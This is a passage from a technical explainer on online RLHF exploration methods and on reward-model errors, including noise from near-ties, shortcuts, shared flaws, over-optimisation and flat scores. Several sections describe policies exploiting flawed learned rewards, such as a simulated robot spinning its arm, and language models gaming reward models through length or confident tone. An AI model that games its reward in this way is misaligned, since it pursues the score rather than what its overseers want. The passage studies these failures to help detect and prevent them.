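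Li and Yan prove that the policy can remain below the best score for κ or exp(r_max)/2 rounds, whichever is smaller. The theorem is weak because it guarantees a loss of only 0.01, with a probability of at least 1/64. But in the bad case, the policy splits its answers evenly between the two good ones, which puts it about 0.93 below the best score when β = 0.1.

An experiment with a real language model supports the second example. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model as the annotator. When both answers in a pair came from the current policy, the win rate against the initial model rose from 87.0% in the second round to 91.2% in the third. When one answer came from the initial model, the win rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. The paper's table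 appears to swap the two average rewards for the third round. With that corrected, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 when both answers came from the current policy, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 when one came from the initial model.

### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan's remedy is to replace the fixed baseline with the latest policy. In each round, the optimistic update favours answers that might be much better than the current policy's. Annotators then compare an answer from the updated policy with one from the policy just before it. This tests whether the possible gain is real, and the baseline gets stronger as training continues.

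The guarantee concerns regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best one over all rounds. After T rounds the regret grows roughly as

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards 0. With β = 0.1, halving the average shortfall takes about 4.3 times as many rounds, and with β = 1 it takes 8 times as many. Earlier methods have a slightly better rate in T, but their bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with r_max/β. In Li and Yan's bound, the other factors grow only as powers of the reward range and the number of possible answers. A poor reference model adds a factor of κ^β, which is only 2.5 when κ is 10,000 and β is 0.1.

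They suspect that a slower rate in T is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factor, but haven't proved it.

### Improving the opponent in stages

Chen and colleagues solve a similar problem with SE-POPO. They trace the exponential factor to the flat ends of the logistic function. At a reward gap of 10, an error of 0.00001 in the estimated preference probability causes an error of about 0.2 in the reward. At a gap of 1, the same error causes a reward error of 0.00005.

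SE-POPO avoids large gaps by working in stages:

1. Hold one policy fixed as the opponent, starting with the reference model.
2. Train a new policy against it, with a bonus for answers that might have a high probability of beating the opponent. XPO's bonus is for answers that might have a high reward.
3. Make the trained policy the next opponent, and repeat.

Beating a weak opponent guarantees an answer better than the opponent's by a constant amount, though it doesn't show which answer is best. After a number of stages roughly equal to the reward range, the opponent is good enough for the remaining comparisons to be informative.

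The proven bound on the number of labels grows with the seventh power of the reward range, R. It was the first such bound for online RLHF that isn't exponential in R, but R⁷ is still very large. If earlier bounds grew exactly as e^R, the new one would be smaller only for ranges above about 22, ignoring constants. At a reward gap of 22, Bradley–Terry implies that an annotator would prefer the worse response only once in 3.6 billion comparisons. The idea of a gradually stronger opponent is more useful than the bound.

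In the version they ran, Chen and colleagues simplified the bonus to a term that lowers the probability of the opponent's answers. This version made the model's answers about 4% longer than DPO did.

### A bonus for what past comparisons left out

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute the bonus from the comparisons that annotators have already made. Their method, DEPO, represents each answer by 512 numbers derived from the language model's last layer. For a pair whose features differ by d, the bonus is proportional to

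√(dᵀ V⁻¹ d)

where V adds up ddᵀ over all past pairs, plus a small constant on the diagonal. This resembles the Fisher information from earlier pairs without the factor p(1 − p).

Suppose 100 past pairs differed by one unit in length, none differed in whether they asked about other medicines, and the constant is 1. A new pair that differs by one unit only in length gets √(1/101), or about 0.1. A new pair that differs only in whether the responses ask about other medicines gets 1, about ten times as much.

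In theory, the policy should look for answers with a large bonus. In practice, the bonus applies only to answers the policy has already sampled, and raises their probability. The effect is strongest for uncertain answers that the policy has started to avoid. This could keep the model from abandoning a rare behaviour after one unlucky label, but only if that behaviour, or something similar, has been sampled at least once.

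Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with the earlier methods over three rounds, using the same base model and automatic annotator as Chen and colleagues. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, with labels based on which of two programs passed more tests.

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Coverage | Medium coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
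| DPO | 72.5% | 36.1% | 0.73 | 14.5% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2% | 0.75 | 15.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.2% | 40.1% | 0.77 | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6% | 0.81 | 18.8% |

*Coverage measures how evenly the labelled pairs spread over the directions of the feature space, with 1 as the maximum. The paper lists SE-POPO as POPO.*

The exploration methods produced broader coverage and better models, but most of the improvement came from repeated rounds of ordinary DPO. DPO alone raised the base model's AlpacaEval score of 10.2% by 26 points, and DEPO added another five. On held-out prompts, the four methods were within two points of one another. DEPO's theoretical bound still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards, so it doesn't replace SE-POPO's bound.

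### From three answers to a language model

Li and Yan's guarantee applies to a short list of unrelated answers. Their bound contains the square of the number of answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 possible answers of 200 tokens, and the guarantee is meaningless at that scale unless the answers share features. They list prompts and richer settings as future work.

Shared features make the first failure less likely, since the reward model doesn't have to learn about every wording separately. They don't help with a trait that never differs within a pair.

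The first example also starts from a single pair. If developers labelled 100 pairs from the uniform reference model before the first update, the chance of never seeing the good answer would be (2/3)^200, which is practically zero. But if the reference model gave that answer only once in 100,000 samples, 100 pairs would miss it 99.8% of the time. So developers who label in large batches risk missing behaviour that is already rare before training.

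The proofs also assume that each policy reaches its exact optimum, so a real policy may keep producing rare answers for longer than the examples suggest. The second failure applies more easily to real policies, because it requires only that one side of each comparison is much worse. The experiment with the initial Llama model shows the same pattern.

None of the language-model experiments directly tests whether a method reaches behaviour that the policy would otherwise never sample. Win rates can rise because a model gets better at its usual kind of answer. To test this directly, researchers could choose a trait that the initial model shows about once in 100,000 answers, have annotators strongly prefer it, and count the labels each method needs before the trait becomes common.

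## Reward-model errors that uniform candidates leave behind

Developers usually check a reward model by holding back some labelled pairs and counting how often its scores agree with the annotators' choices. If the candidates are alike, the held-back pairs are alike in the same ways, so a reward model can pass this check and still have serious errors.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* how misleading the check can be. They trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons per task, which a program labeled using the true reward.

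| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the reward model scored the worse policy above the better one, so the training algorithm didn't cause the failure. The pool of robot runs varied in quality, from expert to random behaviour, but not in some other respects that mattered.

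### Noise from near-ties

When two candidates are nearly tied, the label is close to a coin flip, but the loss treats it as a real preference. A large reward model can fit such labels by assigning higher scores to whatever features happened to distinguish the winners.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, looked for unreliable pairs by tracking each pair's loss over several passes of training. They called a pair ambiguous if its loss fluctuated and the model's predictions stayed near chance. When they read the ambiguous pairs, they found some whose two responses people would struggle to tell apart. They then trained reward models on different groups of pairs from HH-RLHF, used each to train a chat model, and had GPT-4 compare the chat models' answers with reference answers.

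| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently easy to fit | 41% / 22% | 64% / 18% |
| All | 32% / 25% | 40% / 21% |
| Ambiguous | 25% / 47% | 23% / 18% |

With ambiguous pairs, the helpfulness model lost far more often than it won, while the harmlessness model mostly tied, which suggests it had learned little. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) isolates the cause better with a simulation that varied the share of pairs with a preference probability between 40% and 60%. As that share grew from 10% to 80%, the learned reward led to worse choices.

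DPO has the same weakness, and similar pairs also risk making both answers less likely. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores. Their version of DPO, which can treat a pair as tied or mislabelled, won about 58% of comparisons with ordinary DPO when no pairs were replaced and 68.5% when 30% were. This suggests that ties hurt ordinary DPO, although the comparison doesn't measure how much worse it became.

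Training a second reward model on a new set of labels for the same pairs can show whether the first has fitted noise. If the two models often rank near-ties in opposite orders, they probably both have. Low accuracy on near-ties isn't enough to show this, because even a perfect reward model would match only 62% of single labels at a reward gap of 0.5.

More labels can correct this error if enough of them are on similar pairs for the mistakes to cancel. Until then, a few mistakes can do a lot of damage. When Tien and colleagues made their simulated annotator choose according to Bradley–Terry, it mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high while the policies got much worse, and in one test a larger dataset seemed to make them even worse. Each pair had only one label, so no other labels on the same pair could offset an error.

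Developers can also let annotators mark ties. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a forced choice records hesitation and conviction identically. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, adds ties between two good videos to the training data, which discourages the reward model from giving one of them an extreme score because of an incidental detail. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* keeps the near-ties but uses them for supervised fine-tuning instead of a preference loss.

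Filtering is riskier because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, a reward model that selects its own training data will keep the labels that agree with its mistakes. They instead train two reward models that select data for each other, which worked better. But if both models score questions about other medicines too low, they could still discard the few labels that would correct this error.

### Shortcuts

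When two answers don't differ in any important way, the reward model can learn to rely on any incidental difference that predicts the label. In the reaching robot's training data, for example, high rewards went with slightly faster arm movements, so the reward model partly rewarded speed. The policy then folded the arm and spun it very fast. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the robot's performance.

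Developers can't easily remove length or tone from a text. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a training set in which the politer answer wins. The politer answers were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedging words. After training, the correlation between the reward model's preferences and the difference in hedging between the two answers rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

This experiment shows that reward models learn from unbalanced style, but not that uniform candidates make the problem worse. Two answers from one policy usually differ less in style than answers from two models, and always preferring the same model's answers produced the worst reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Uniform candidates could still make the problem worse if their differences in substance shrink even more than their differences in style. That is plausible for two explanations of how to poach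 an egg, but it is an inference.

To test for a shortcut, developers can write pairs that differ only in the suspect feature and see whether the scores change. *SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs with and without formatting to find which parts of a reward model respond to it. The results were unstable with 50 pairs but stable with 100 or more. Developers can also plant a shortcut, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) did with the opening "Sure, here is the response:". A standard reward model trained with the phrase did 11.4 points worse on familiar data than one trained without it.

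Penalising the shortcut may only replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an existing reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty made answers shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

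Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if developers know the true reward of every answer in the set. Optimising against the corrected reward moves the policy towards different answers, which the test set may not contain. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with the evidence needed to rule out a shifted bias. They advise optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward model, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

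More labels don't stop a reward model from relying on a shortcut, such as length, that favors the better answer in nearly every pair. Developers need pairs in which the shortcut favors the worse answer, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Sometimes they can find these in the existing pool, but a uniform pool may not contain any.

### Flaws that every candidate shares

Suppose a model cites invented sources in all its medical answers. People who checked the sources would value real ones at 3 units of reward and each step up in confident tone at 1 unit.

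1. Every candidate cites invented sources, so the value of real ones cancels out of every comparison. The labels show only that people like a confident tone.
2. The reward model learns a weight of 1 for tone. Its weight for real sources stays where it started, say at 0.
3. The held-out pairs also contain only invented sources. On those pairs, the reward model predicts people's choices as well as any model could.
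4. A later policy can search a medical library and cites real sources in half of its answers. If the tone is the same, both kinds of answer get the same score, so training does nothing to increase the share with real sources.
5. Real studies are often inconclusive, so suppose the answers that cite them sound one step less confident. They now score 1 unit lower. With β = 0.5, training cuts their share from 50% to 12%. With the true reward, they would be 2 units better and their share would rise to 98%.

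A real reward model might have learned something about citations before training on any comparisons, so its score for real sources could be better or worse than 0. But if that score is wrong, the labels do not correct it.

Another million labels on the old pool would only make the reward model's weight for tone more precise. For the model to learn the value of real sources, developers need to add answers that contain them. If the tone is the same, about 95% of annotators who check the sources would prefer the answer with real ones. Annotators who don't check would still judge by tone, so developers also need to give them time and working links.

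*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a labelling scheme that can expose such gaps. When the supplied documents contain an answer, the scheme compares two responses on four criteria in order: whether each attempts an answer, is supported by the documents, is correct, and is complete. The first criterion on which the responses differ decides the winner. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 had a winner, and the paper records which criterion decided each. In the medical example, the same record would reveal the problem before training, because it would show that "supported by its sources" had decided no comparisons.

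This only works for traits that developers have thought of. A more general check is to ask whether the better answer is good enough to use. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets people reject an answer in favour of an "outside option", so a reward above zero means people would rather accept the answer than reject it. If careful annotators reject most of the winners, the candidates probably share a flaw, though developers still have to find out what it is.

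The cancellation is a mathematical result, but none of these experiments deliberately gave all the candidates the same flaw to measure the damage. The closest is a version of the feeding task in which the reward model's inputs left out information about the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the inputs included that information. The parallel is loose because the information was missing from the reward model's inputs, not from the candidates.

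### Wrong scores outside the labelled range

The feeding robot's reward model also scored the spoon's position wrongly. In nearly all of the training runs, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward being farther along that path instead of being closer to the mouth. The two rules agree only in front of the face, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the head and even past it.

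As training changes a language model's answers, they can leave the labelled range in a similar way. The result is over-optimisation, where the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether repeated rounds of labelling prevent it. In each of four rounds, the latest policy (410 million parameters) wrote new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and trained a policy against it.

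| Decision | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to use | All rounds, the latest round, or a sample of the same size from all rounds | All rounds worked best. The sample was slightly better than the latest round alone. |
| Which reward model to use | The latest, a combination of all scores, or one with averaged weights | The options performed similarly. Combining scores helped more with larger reward models. |
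| Which policy to start from | The original, the latest, or a blend | The original was the most reliable. The latest often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation. |

In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, every method of choosing labels prevented this collapse when training restarted from the original policy. One method used only the latest labels, so it had no more labels than the first round. The improvement must therefore come mainly from the new candidates.

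Using all the labels worked better still, but using a sample from all rounds worked only slightly better than using the latest round alone. This suggests that once the reward model has been trained on fresh candidates, the number of labels matters more than mixing old and new ones. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. The KL penalty was extremely weak (β = 0.0001), so the collapse was probably more severe than it would be in ordinary training.

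Tien and colleagues had less success. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten runs from the latest policy, labelled the new pairs and continued training, but the robot still performed badly, possibly because they kept updating the same reward model and policy. Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model from scratch and found that restarting the policy was safer too. New candidates may be necessary but not sufficient to correct this kind of error.

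Developers can detect this by saving the policy at several points during training and having people compare its answers with those from earlier points. If the reward model's scores keep rising but people no longer prefer the newer answers, it is time to stop training and collect new labels. Both experiments show that reward models make errors outside their training data. Neither varied candidate diversity while holding the number of labels fixed, so the claim that a more uniform pool makes the errors start sooner is an inference.

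### Scores too flat to teach

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly if its scores are too close together. In reinforcement learning, the policy samples several answers and becomes more likely to give those that score above its average. If three correctly ranked answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, each update will be tiny.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared gap between two random answers. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

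(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum rises by a factor of 10. The proof also shows that the gradient stays small for some time, so the policy can't quickly escape the flat region.

To test the theory, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They first put all the scores on a common scale.

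| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked answers perfectly but scored them close together improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early on, an imperfect reward model could work better than the true reward. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models,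 and accuracy matters more in longer training, when the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

The link to uniform candidates is an inference, and the table partly contradicts it. Training on the policy's own answers produced the highest variance, even though those answers all came from one model. Learning to separate the answers the policy gives seems to have mattered more than seeing answers from many models.

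Uniformity can still flatten scores in two ways. If most labels are coin flips, the reward gaps that fit them best are close to 0. A narrow policy can also reduce the variance of the scores, which depends on the answers it samples. In the toothache example, direct answers score 0.5 higher than answers that ask about other medicines. When the policy gives each kind half the time, the variance is 0.0625. When it favors one kind by 148 to 1, the variance is about 0.0017, and the theorem's minimum training time is more than three times as long. This is harmless if the remaining answers are good, but if they are bad, the policy is slow to improve.

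Developers can test for flat scores by sampling, say, 16 answers per prompt from the policy they are about to train and comparing their scores. They should repeat the test for each new policy, because Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one language model to another. Multiplying all the scores by 10 increases their variance, but it is a poor remedy because it also magnifies the reward model's errors and has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by 10. More labels help if the policy's answers differ in quality and the reward model hasn't learned to separate them, but if the answers are nearly the same, developers need new answers.

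### More labels or new candidates

| Error | More labels on similar pairs | New candidates | Link to low diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from near-ties | Help, but slowly | Help by widening the reward gap | Experiments show that ambiguous pairs do harm |
| Shortcuts | Don't help if the shortcut nearly always goes with the winner | Help if they separate the shortcut from quality | Inferred |
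| Shared flaws | Don't help | Necessary, and annotators must notice the difference | Follows from the mathematics, with no direct experiment |
| Wrong scores outside the range | Help only within the range | Necessary, but may not be enough | Experiments show errors outside the range, but don't vary diversity |
| Flat scores | Help if real differences exist | Necessary if the answers are nearly the same | Inferred, with mixed evidence |

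The benefit of new candidates is easy to mistake for the benefit of more labels. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, the feeding robot's success rate rose from 6% to 60%. But they made the larger dataset by comparing 324 runs instead of 40, so it also contained many more kinds of behaviour. The other two robots improved much less, from 4% to 10% at reaching and from 0% to 1% at scratching.

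### Building a better test set

A useful test set should include the answers that the reward model will have to score during training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 answers per prompt from each of four models, on tasks where a program can check the answers. They then measured the quality of the answer that each reward model scored highest as the number of answers grew from 1 to 32. With a good reward model, the top-scoring answer should get better as the number grows. On programming problems, it eventually got worse for many reward models, which means that those models gave high scores to some rare bad answers.

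Frick and colleagues drop prompts on which all 32 answers are right or all are wrong, because a reward model's choice among them would make no difference. Developers looking for shared flaws should keep the prompts on which every answer fails and add a good answer from another source. For the medical model, an expert could replace the invented sources in an answer with real ones and leave the rest unchanged. A reward model that has learned to judge only tone would score the two versions about equally.

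The test set should also include pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style, as RM-Bench does. Results from *Patterning in Practice* show why a single average is misleading.

| Reward model | Style favours the better answer | Similar style | Style favours the worse answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 66.5% |
| After the paper's correction | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
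| After a correction for length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 61.7% |

The paper's correction appears to do slightly worse on average, but it made the reward model depend much less on style. Correcting for length alone went too far and reversed the bias.

Even a published test set can contain shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the labels. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for them and found that apologetic refusals in the safety questions predicted the label every time they occurred. Length helped predict the labels even in the ties subset. Developers can check their own test sets by measuring how well length, formatting and stock phrases alone predict the winner.

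It also helps to report a reward model's accuracy in its weakest category, not just its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose DPO training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting chat models. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted people's ranking of the chat models better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. That figure is imprecise with only nine reward models, but the result makes sense because a policy in training can exploit whichever kind of answer the reward model scores least accurately.
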